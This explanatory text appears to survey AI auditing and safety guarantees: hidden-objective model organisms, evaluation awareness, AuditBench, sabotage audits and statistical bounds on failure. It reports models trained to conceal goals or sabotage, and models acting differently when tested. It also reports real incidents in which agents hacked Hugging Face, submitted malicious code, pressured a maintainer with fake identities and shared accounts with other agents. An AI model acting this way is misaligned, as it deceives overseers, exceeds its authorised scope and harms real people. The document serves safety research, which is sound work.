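Language models raise the same question, because a set of habits and a general goal can fit the same training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model that let them tell the two apart. They generated documents claiming that reward models have 52 strange biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and penalising advice to see a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on these fictional claims, and then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases.

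The model also acted on the other five biases, which it would have had no reason to do if it had only picked up 47 habits. It exploited new biases that it first met in a news article in its prompt, and did so more often when the article attributed the bias to reward models than when it attributed the bias to, say, mathematicians or academic reviewers. A version trained without the documents behaved this way much less often. The model seems to have learned to do whatever reward models supposedly like, a goal that covers more than the behaviours its training rewarded. Marks and colleagues designed the training to produce that outcome, so the experiment doesn't show how often such goals arise unintentionally.

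### What passing a test can establish

Researchers exposed the CoinRun agent's goal by moving the coin. This kind of test becomes much less reliable if a system's behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested. Researchers call this dependence evaluation awareness. A system has it if it responds to any feature that is more common in tests than in ordinary use, so the term doesn't imply anything like human awareness.

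Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about what tests can establish in that case. It has three assumptions:

1. Evaluators observe the system in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The system's responses can depend on a cue z that is correlated with being tested.
3. Two hypotheses about the system, θ and θ′, predict the same responses in every tested interaction but different responses elsewhere.

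No behavioural test using those interactions can distinguish θ from θ′. For a given cue, the probability of any test record is the probability of the evaluator's questions multiplied by the probability of the system's answers. The questions don't depend on which hypothesis is true, and by assumption 3 the answers don't either. Both hypotheses therefore give every record the same probability, even after averaging over the possible cues, so no method of analysing the records can do better than guessing. Some systems that would pass the same test may still behave badly in use, and a pass doesn't rule them out.

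The proof is short because it relies mostly on assumption 3. It would hold even without a cue, since a finite set of tests can't by itself show what a system does on other inputs. But a cue limits what more testing can achieve. When nothing distinguishes tests from use, evaluators can estimate how often a system fails by testing it on a random sample of real requests. With a cue present in every test, they could run another million and still learn nothing about what the system does without it.

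A simulation in the paper shows how large the difference could be. An agent has to cross a bridge over lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in testing, but only half the time in use. Santos-Grueiro compared an agent that always avoided the lava with one programmed to take a risky short cut when guardrails were scarce. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time and the risky one 0.008%. In use, the cautious agent failed 0.024% of the time and the risky one 48.381%.

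He also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and use. If the two settings are equally likely beforehand, and the system's observations carry I nats of information about which one it is in, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I). If the only cue is right 60% of the time, it carries about 0.02 nats, so the difference is at most about 20 percentage points. If the cue is right only 51% of the time, the limit is about two points. Making tests more like real use therefore lowers the limit on how much behaviour can differ between them, but even a two-point difference is far too large if the action would be disastrous.

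### A small demonstration and its limits

To show that a real language model could meet the theorem's assumptions, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to output one harmless label when its instructions stated that it was under evaluation and another when they stated that it was in use. It output the correct label every time on prompts held out from training. Anyone who saw only the evaluation label would have had no evidence of the other one.

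The behaviour was fragile. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions but kept their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9%. He describes the fall from 100% as a "policy risk gap" of about 0.84, but this mostly reflects the model losing the output format. It gave no valid label in two-thirds of the cases. Of the 960 valid labels it did give, 959 were the evaluation label, so it almost never switched unexpectedly to its other behaviour.

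One objection to worrying about such systems is that training favours simple solutions, and behaving differently in tests is more complicated than behaving the same way everywhere. Santos-Grueiro replies that about 1,500 examples and standard fine-tuning were enough to produce the conditional behaviour. This shows that a small model can easily learn the behaviour, but not that training would produce it unintentionally, because the examples taught it directly.

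Santos-Grueiro considers testing indispensable for finding failures and filtering out incompetent systems, and he says the theorem doesn't make good behaviour in tests evidence of deception. In his view, benchmarks can be accurate about the situations they cover, but a good score doesn't prove a general property of the model. He also accepts that evaluators could in principle identify a system's policy if they knew it was too simple to respond to context. This exception doesn't cover modern language models, which are useful largely because they respond to context.

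### Evaluation awareness in frontier models

Developers now measure evaluation awareness in their most capable models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a published report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded. The model's written reasoning doesn't always mention this awareness, so counting explicit mentions would underestimate it. Anthropic reports the same for Claude Opus 4.8. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 explicitly mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

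A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, but the theorem concerns cases where behaviour does change. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on texts describing evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that evaluation awareness can make models look safer than they are.

The experiment changed the models deliberately, so it doesn't show how much of any commercial model's score comes from evaluation awareness. To find out, developers could compare behaviour with and without the cues, or compare test results with records of real use. But removing the known cues may leave others that nobody has noticed, and real use contains few of the extreme situations that tests create.

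### The blind auditing game

Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need evidence beyond a system's inputs and outputs. Two systems that give identical answers in a test might still compute them differently, so evaluators could use a record of their internal activity to tell them apart. He doesn't claim that existing tools can reliably distinguish such systems.

Marks and colleagues had already tried this kind of investigation in 2025, using the model they had trained to please reward models. They had also trained it not to reveal its objective when questioned. Four teams that knew nothing about the training then examined it. The plan allowed about a day for open-ended investigation and up to two more days to explain one odd behaviour, ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself. This was one of the five biases left out of the final training. To succeed, a team had to trace this behaviour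 to the model's fictional knowledge about reward models and identify more than 90% of the biases.

| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Time to the key discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data | Yes | 1.5 hours by one researcher |
| 2 | Model weights, training data | Yes | 11 hours (31 researcher-hours) |
| 3 | Model weights, training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 6 hours (10 researcher-hours) |
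| 4 | Questions and answers only | No | Over 14 hours without success (over 70 researcher-hours) |

A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. The researcher on team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI system with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. One of them responded to text about reward-model biases. The examples of text that activated this feature led the researcher to the planted documents, which made up only one in 10,000 sequences in the pretraining data the team had received.

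Team 2 started by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits, such as adding a film recommendation to the end of an unrelated answer. It then looked for features that were active when the model showed those habits. After several more steps, it too found a feature related to reward-model biases.

Team 3 used the model only through its inputs and outputs, even though it had the weights. The team wrote the opening words of hundreds of replies and let the model continue them. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the training data. The team found the documents slightly earlier, through a coincidence involving an invented name, but Marks and colleagues are confident that the planned search would have found them immediately.

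Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the biased behaviours. It came close at times, and noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy 8.5 out of 10 on average. Without the training data, however, the team couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that someone had trained each quirk into the model separately. The model would describe the Oxford study and all 52 biases if asked about the study directly, but the team didn't know to ask about it.

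Access to training data seems to have mattered more than any particular tool. Team 3 succeeded without sparse autoencoders, and Marks and colleagues later found that searching the training data by meaning could have replaced them in team 1's solution. Sparse autoencoders outperformed such searches in some other cases. Four teams that differed in size and background are too few to separate the effects of data access and tools cleanly. Team 4 differed from the others in its access, but it also consisted of researchers from outside Anthropic.

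Marks and colleagues count a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across a wide range of settings, including unfamiliar ones. They note that a model with one objective may also have others. The game suggests that finding a hidden objective is good evidence that it exists, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the model has none. Team 4 spent more than 70 researcher-hours and did not find the model's hidden objective.

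### Automated auditors

Human auditing games are slow, and people who know the answer to a game can't play it again. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a public copy of the model so that other researchers can test their tools on it. Results from a single model are still limited evidence of which tools work.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Each behaviour has four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and one model in each pair was trained more strongly against confessing.

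An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model by chatting with it and, in most tests, using one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as successful if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool, making 896 runs per tool.

Three of the tools use the model in unusual ways. In text completion, the model continues text outside the normal chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the model's reply. Each tool came in a basic version and an assisted version, in which another AI model wrote a varied set of prompts and collected the results.

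| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Basic versions of these three tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The averages hide large differences between models. With assisted text completion, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. But on models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger secrecy training, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who had tested an auditing tool only on the easier models would have been far too confident in it.

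Tools that examine the model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that use only its outputs. On the easiest group of models, the five internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models with the stronger secrecy training, the agent did slightly worse with them than with ordinary chat. They were useful in some cases. For one model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with either assisted text completion or assisted prefilling.

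The investigating agent caused some of the poor results. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have used basic text completion, it never did. A sparse autoencoder picked up features about competitive programming in a model that faked solutions to impossible coding problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following those up. Better investigating agents could therefore get more out of the same tools.

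The tools also differed in which behaviours they helped the agent find. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, the agent identified models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, compared with 17 runs with chat alone. It identified a concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs with the summaries and 60 with chat alone. A real audit would combine several tools, so its success rate could be higher than any figure in the table.

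On the other hand, the agent's task in these tests was made easier because it knew that something was hidden and had ten guesses. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often an auditor misses a problem but not how often it raises a false alarm about a normal model.

### Planted goals and natural ones

Researchers plant goals so that they can check an audit's findings against a known answer. Goals that arise during ordinary training could be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small, readable part of a network's internal activity. A goal that grew out of many influences in training might leave no such trace. In the blind auditing game, the training data also contained documents that stated the secret outright, and auditors are unlikely to find such documents for a goal that arose naturally.

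Other differences could make natural goals easier to find. The researchers trained their models specifically not to confess, which Marks and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. A model might reveal a natural goal as soon as someone asked about it. The CoinRun agent did not hide its goal, and moving one coin was enough to reveal what it had learned.

Most of AuditBench's planted behaviours are also habits rather than goals in the sense of a ranking over outcomes. An auditor can report that a model flatters people without knowing what it would sacrifice to do so. In the previous section's damage example, the equivalent is learning that the robot takes damage into account but not how much weight it gives to damage. Finding the behaviour is useful, but predicting the model's choices in new situations requires knowing how it trades that behaviour off against other things.

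### A test of a developer's own audit

Anthropic audits its models for misaligned behaviour before releasing them, and has cited these audits in a risk report as evidence that its current models are unlikely to sabotage the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of this process. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign models for comparison. All five came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal systems.

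An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 instructions. A researcher who normally has this role in Anthropic's audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He correctly identified all five, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

Without the researcher, the agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent's summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into averages and an overall report. All five models behaved erratically at times, so a few clear cases of sabotage hardly affected the average. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. Any audit that looks for rare behaviour and reports an average could miss it in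 the same way.

A model's actions alone can be misleading. In one conversation, a supposed employee pressed a saboteur model to release another AI model without authorisation. In its private reasoning, the saboteur stated that its real aim was sabotage and considered whether the request was a test. It then refused, as a well-behaved model would have done, so only its reasoning revealed its aim.

Five models make a small sample, and guessing at random would get all five right one time in 32. The saboteurs were also easy to catch in some ways, because they had no training in hiding their intentions and sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more evidence to find. On the other hand, the benign models misbehaved more than the models Anthropic sells. The researchers say that if the benign models had behaved as well as the commercial ones, average scores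 alone would have been enough to identify every saboteur. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. They leave subtle, secretive and evaluation-aware saboteurs to future work.

### What developers' assessments claim

System cards report the results of such audits alongside many other tests. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers topics including reward hacking, the ability to carry out sabotage, and evaluation awareness. Because the assessment is broad, a weakness in one method does not necessarily determine the overall conclusion.

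The verdicts are mostly comparisons. According to the June 2026 card, Mythos 5 behaves about as well as Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than all other earlier Claude models. Sonnet 5 improves on Sonnet 4.6 in most alignment measures, including how often it takes risky actions on its own initiative, but is slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. These claims about behaviour under test can be true and useful to a customer choosing between models, but none of them establishes that a model ranks outcomes as its overseers would.

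Evaluation awareness also complicates comparisons between models. Sonnet 5 mentions more often than earlier models that it is being tested, and it gets better alignment results than its predecessor. Some of the improvement could come from recognising tests, or the two changes could be unrelated, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

Assessments can also find problems that nobody has hidden. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model is aware, as it acts, that these actions are transgressive. This analysis is more informative than a record of the actions alone because it counts against the explanation that the model didn't recognise the limit.

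A similar pattern appeared at OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann quotes METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, whose investigation called the event a "misalignment incident". One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too.

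In that case, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it put continuing with the task above staying within its scope, so no auditor had to uncover a secret loyalty. Developers can test for that ranking by giving an agent, in a sealed environment, a task it can complete only by unauthorised means. As with any other behavioural test, a refusal would be strong evidence only if the agent had no sign that the situation was artificial.

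## What a safety guarantee over input distributions says

Knowing a model's goal is not enough to predict how often the model will fail. A distributional guarantee is a proved or statistical bound on the probability of a defined failure over a stated set of input distributions.

Take a company that wants its coding agent never to touch files outside the project it is working on. A complete guarantee would have five parts:

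- a failure definition, such as changing or deleting a file outside the project folder
- a judge that detects failures, such as a program that compares the disk before and after each task
- a set of input distributions, such as tasks in the same mix as last year's requests from staff
- a bound, such as at most 3 failures in 10,000 tasks
- a confidence level, such as 95%

The bound means little without the other parts of the guarantee. The definition above doesn't cover an agent wiping a database over the network, and the judge would miss a file that the agent changed and then restored. The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure, not the probability that this particular agent is safe. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the tests would have gone this well at most 5% of the time.

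A guarantee also applies to only one version of a system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made such attacks without authorisation more often than OpenAI's earlier models, so good results for those models would have been a poor guide to Astra's behaviour.

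### Failure rates and goals

A system can fail rarely and still have a bad goal, or have a good goal and fail often.

| | Goal ranks options as overseers would | Goal ranks them differently |
|---|---|---|
| Fails rarely on the stated inputs | A warehouse robot with the right damage weights, in a familiar warehouse | The CoinRun agent, when the coin is always at the far right |
| Fails often on the stated inputs | A power-grid agent that keeps overloading lines because it doesn't know they need maintenance | The CoinRun agent, when the coin could be anywhere |

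The CoinRun agent is in both rows because moving the coin changed its failure rate but not its goal. A distributional guarantee shows only which row a system belongs in, and only for the inputs it covers. That may be enough for a company whose inputs will never change. Otherwise, knowing the system's goal helps predict what it will do on untested inputs.

### Three strengths of guarantee

Let f(x) be the probability that a system fails on input x, and P the distribution of inputs in testing. A guarantee with bound b can make any of three claims, from weakest to strongest:

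1. The average failure rate over one known distribution is at most b, so Σ P(x)f(x) ≤ b.
2. The average is at most b for every distribution Q within a stated distance of P, so Σ Q(x)f(x) ≤ b for all of them.
3. The failure rate is at most b on every single input in a stated set, so f(x) ≤ b throughout the set.

An agent might never fail on 99% of requests but fail half the time on the other, more difficult 1%. Its average failure rate is 0.5%. That rate could reach 5% if difficult requests became ten times as common, and a user who sent only difficult requests would see a rate of 50%. A developer could truthfully quote any of these figures.

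A worst-case bound is the strongest claim because it holds for every distribution over the inputs in its set, but it does not cover inputs outside that set.

### What a clean test record shows

A developer who runs n independent tests and sees no failures can bound the failure rate p on the tested distribution. A system with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any rate for which this probability is below 0.05. The boundary is where

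(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p gives p ≈ ln(20)/n, or about 3/n.

After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate is therefore at most about 0.03%, which would still allow up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass all the tests about 90% of the time, and then fail about 10,000 times in a billion uses. To limit the expected number of failures to one in a billion uses, a developer would need about three billion clean tests, or a way to estimate the rate without waiting for failures to occur.

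The tests have to be independent. If the developer generated the 10,000 prompts from 100 templates, and the agent fails on either all prompts from a template or none, then the prompts count as only 100 tests and the bound is 3%.

Testing many versions also undermines the calculation. A version that fails at exactly the boundary rate has a 5% chance of a clean record. If a developer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one gets a clean record is 64%. Releasing the version that passes is a form of best-of-n selection, with the test result as the proxy. Running a fresh set of tests on the chosen version would fix this, as long as the developer didn't then repeat the process.

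### Correcting for the judge

If the judge misses a share m of failures, it detects them at a rate of only p(1 − m). A clean record then bounds the detected rate at 3/n, so the true rate is at most

3/(n(1 − m))

The developer also has to estimate m, usually by giving the judge known failures. If the judge misses 5 out of 50, the observed miss rate is 10%, but with 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 20%. Each of the two bounds can be wrong 5% of the time, so a conclusion that depends on both has a confidence level of only 90%.

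False alarms matter less here, because people can check each flagged case. A judge that always misses one kind of failure is a more serious problem. If none of the 50 known failures is of that kind, the estimate of m will be too low. Developers often use another language model as the judge, and in 2025 AISI published a statistical framework for assessing how reliable such judges are.

### Correcting for different inputs

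The density ratio measures how many times likelier an input is in use than in testing, and w is its maximum. If Q is the distribution in use, then Q(x) ≤ wP(x) for every input, and so

Σ Q(x)f(x) ≤ w Σ P(x)f(x)

The failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in testing. This is the argument behind the quantilizer's bound on harm, applied to inputs instead of actions. Combining it with the other corrections gives a bound of

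3w/(n(1 − m))

If 1% of the test prompts were in Welsh but 20% of real ones are, w is 20. Even this modest change greatly affects the result of 10,000 clean tests.

| Assumptions | Bound on failure rate | Failures allowed in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge, same inputs | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| Judge misses up to 20% of failures | 0.0375% | 375,000 |
| Judge misses up to 20%, and w = 20 | 0.75% | 7.5 million |

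The last figure is for the worst case, in which every failure occurs on Welsh prompts. The developer could get a much tighter bound by testing more Welsh prompts.

Estimating w is harder than the example suggests. Almost every long prompt is unique, so nobody can compare how often each one appears in testing and in use. Developers have to group prompts by features such as language or topic and assume that each group's failure rate is the same in testing and in use. That assumption will be wrong if, say, users writing in Welsh ask about different things than the test writers did.

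With a perfect judge, the bound from 10,000 clean tests exceeds 100% once w is above about 3,300. An attacker can easily push w past that. If a harmful prompt makes up one in a billion test inputs and the attacker sends it every time, w is a billion, and the original tests give no useful bound on that attacker's success rate.

When a failure depends on a trigger that never appears in testing, w is infinite, and more tests from the same distribution do not help. Santos-Grueiro's lava-crossing agent is an example because guardrails were never scarce in its tests. Evaluation awareness creates the same problem when the trigger is a sign that the test has ended.

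OpenAI added a caveat of this kind to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, cautioning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Conformal risk control

The calculations so far concern a fixed system. Conformal risk control instead adjusts how cautious a system is until its expected failure rate is acceptable. It generalises conformal prediction, which produces sets of answers that contain the correct one with a chosen probability.

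Suppose the coding agent gives each proposed action a risk score and asks a person for approval when the score is above some threshold. A setting λ controls its caution, and a higher λ means that it asks more often. A failure is a harmful action that it takes without asking. The developer runs the agent on n calibration examples, records the loss on each one at each setting, and chooses the lowest λ for which

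(sum of the n losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the acceptable average loss and B is the largest possible loss on one example, which is 1 if the developer counts failures. Adding B treats the next case as the worst possible. With 999 examples and α = 1%, the developer picks the least cautious setting that causes at most nine failures. With fewer than 99 examples, the bound can't be met even if none of them fail, so the agent has to use its safest setting and ask about everything.

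According to *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025), the method assumes that the calibration examples are representative of use, the loss has a maximum, some setting is safe enough, and more caution never increases the loss. The last assumption is reasonable for single actions but might fail over a long task, because an agent may try a more harmful route after a person stops it. The method doesn't require knowledge of how the model works, which makes it attractive for commercial systems whose developers disclose little about them.

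Its guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Snell and Griffiths object that a developer has only one set and wants to know about that one. They therefore calculate a range of plausible loss rates from the observed losses. In the example with nine failures in 999, the average is 1%, as before, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.6%.

When there are no failures, their upper bound is the same one that gives the 3/n rule. Conformal risk control gives a smaller number, 1/(n + 1), but it bounds the failure rate only on average, while 3/n holds with 95% confidence, so the smaller number isn't a better guarantee.

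A weighted version handles a known change in the mix of inputs. Each calibration example counts in proportion to its density ratio, so an example that is 20 times likelier in use counts 20 times as much. The new input gets a weight too, and the developer chooses the lowest λ for which

(weighted sum of the losses + B × weight of the new input)/(sum of all the weights) ≤ α

In the Welsh case, about 10 of the 999 calibration examples would be in Welsh, with a weight of 20 each, and the rest would have a weight of about 0.8. This gives an effective sample size of about 215, by a standard measure. For a new Welsh prompt, the B term alone is about 2%, above the 1% limit, so the agent would have to ask for approval of every action on Welsh tasks until the developer collected more Welsh examples. This is sensible, but it depends on knowing the density ratios and on only the mix of inputs having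 changed.

### Robust training and smoothing

Distributionally robust optimisation prepares for a shift that nobody can predict exactly. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training distribution. The robust version chooses the system's parameters θ to minimise the worst average over a whole set of distributions:

minimise over θ the maximum over Q of E_Q[loss]

If the set contains every distribution with a density ratio of at most w, this maximum is the average loss on the worst 1/w of inputs. When w = 10, the agent that fails on half of its difficult requests has a failure rate of 5% on the worst tenth of inputs, which includes all the difficult ones. Training would concentrate on that tenth, probably making performance on ordinary requests somewhat worse.

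The method produces a system that should cope better with change, but it doesn't provide a bound by itself. The developer measures the worst average on training examples, so they have to confirm it on new ones. They also have to choose the set of distributions. Any density-ratio limit excludes inputs that were absent from training. A limit on KL divergence has the weakness described earlier, since a very rare input can become far more common. Other distances allow new inputs that resemble old ones, but they require a measure of resemblance. For example, "Delete the test files" and "delete the text files" differ by one letter, but only one of them may be what the user wants.

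Randomised smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee over small changes to an input. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, where it takes a majority vote of the classifier's outputs on many noisy copies of an image. A text version can be applied to a filter that flags dangerous prompts. For a 200-word prompt, the system repeatedly keeps 20 words at random, hides the rest and runs the filter on what remains. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags most of these samples.

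An attacker who replaces one word affects only the one in ten runs that keep that word. Replacing three words affects at most 30% of the runs. If 90% of the runs flag the original prompt, at least 60% still flag the altered one, and the system blocks it whichever three words the attacker chose. In practice, the system estimates the 90% from a sample of runs, so the result also has a confidence level.

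The guarantee is that the filter's decision will not change, which is useful only if the decision was right. If the filter wrongly passes the original prompt, smoothing may certify that mistake. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt.

### Certificates for language models

Researchers have recently applied several of these ideas to language models. According to *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), most statistical certification of these models deals with small changes to a prompt's words or to the internal representation of those words. Other work covers bias, multi-turn conversations and how agents choose tools.

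Their own method bounds the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt is acceptable. A program explores the possible replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, always extending the most likely unfinished one. A fixed judge, which they call an oracle, passes or fails each finished reply. If replies with a total probability of 97% have passed, 1% have failed and 2% are unfinished, the chance of an acceptable reply is between 97% and 99%. This range has no sampling error and is correct no matter when the program stops. But the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length.

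Wadhwa and colleagues covered a distribution of prompts by sampling adversarial instructions that an attacker might wrap around a request. They called a case risky if the chance of an acceptable reply was below a chosen threshold. For each of five open models and each of three tasks (privacy, insecure code and toxic language), they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the cases in the distribution were risky.

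This result has all five parts of a guarantee, but it certifies danger rather than safety. It also depends on the oracle, as Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge, because harmfulness has no complete formal definition. They suggest that anyone adopting a model could repeat the calculation with the prompts they expect it to receive. That would help with ordinary changes in use, but not with unexpected prompts.

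### Ten runs out of 122

An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows how much the parts of a guarantee other than the number matter. In a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks, AI agents had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

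Ten failures in 122 runs is a rate of 8.2%. If the runs were independent and shared one underlying failure rate, the exact 95% confidence interval for it would be 4.0% to 14.6%. Ten or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time if the underlying rate were 4.0%, and ten or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time if it were 14.6%.

However, the failure rate varied across the runs. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count.

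| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The overall rate therefore depends on how often AISI ran each model. If AISI had run every model equally often and each model's own rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 3.4%.

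The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One agent's actions could have made later failures more likely, so the true intervals are probably wider than those in the table.

The judge combined automated scanning with expert reading of the transcripts. If it had missed a fifth of the bad runs, the upper end of the overall interval would rise from 14.6% to about 18%. The failure definition also weights every run equally, so a sustained attack on a software project counts the same as a much smaller breach.

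The intervals are least informative about other conditions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The intervals may not even predict AISI's own future results, because open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests.

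Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation. That is about one in 47,000, nearly 4,000 times lower than AISI's rate. But Anthropic meant its test environments to be sealed, and the models reached the internet only because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic also counted successful break-ins, while AISI counted attempts. The two rates measure different failures on different inputs, so comparing them doesn't show which set of models was safer.

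Starting conditions matter just as much within a single model. Anthropic later replayed the most serious run from one point in its transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In the original tests, it had taken unsanctioned action of any kind in 21% of runs. Predicting its behaviour in a new setting would require knowing how often that setting leads to a similar point.

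These rates do not show whether the agents failed through error or because of what they valued. An agent that sincerely believed the maintainer was simulated would have made a mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this possibility for AISI in simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This evidence against a simple mistake came from questioning the model and reading its reasoning, and could not have come from counting failures alone.

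## Estimating and certifying rare failures in language models

A developer who only counts failures needs about three billion tests without one to show that a failure occurs in at most one in a billion uses. To get a useful estimate from fewer tests, the developer has to learn more from each test than whether the model failed. This is possible with language models because they assign an exact probability to every possible reply. Anyone with a model's weights can also examine the internal activity behind each reply.

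### Two sources of chance

A language model's average failure rate, Σ P(x)f(x), averages over both the prompts it receives and the replies it samples, where P(x) is the probability of prompt x and f(x) is the probability that the model's reply to x is a failure. A rate of one in a million could mean that one prompt in a million always fails, or that every prompt fails one time in a million. In the first case, the developer can look for the bad prompts and block them. Blocking won't help if every prompt carries a small risk, and a user who keeps asking will eventually get a bad reply.

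Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much risk comes from sampling alone. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without wording designed to get round refusals. For each request, they generated one reply by choosing the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 replies at random.

| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest-token reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
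|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which replies were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then at this scale it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the models never gave a harmful reply. Some of the failures in the right-hand column could therefore be false alarms.

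Methods for measuring such risks produce either estimates or certificates. An estimate is a best guess and could be wrong by any amount. A certificate is a bound that holds if its assumptions do, either with certainty or, like the 3/n bound, with a stated confidence. Showing that a model is safe enough requires an upper bound on its failure rate, because a lower bound can only show that the model is dangerous.

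### How importance sampling works

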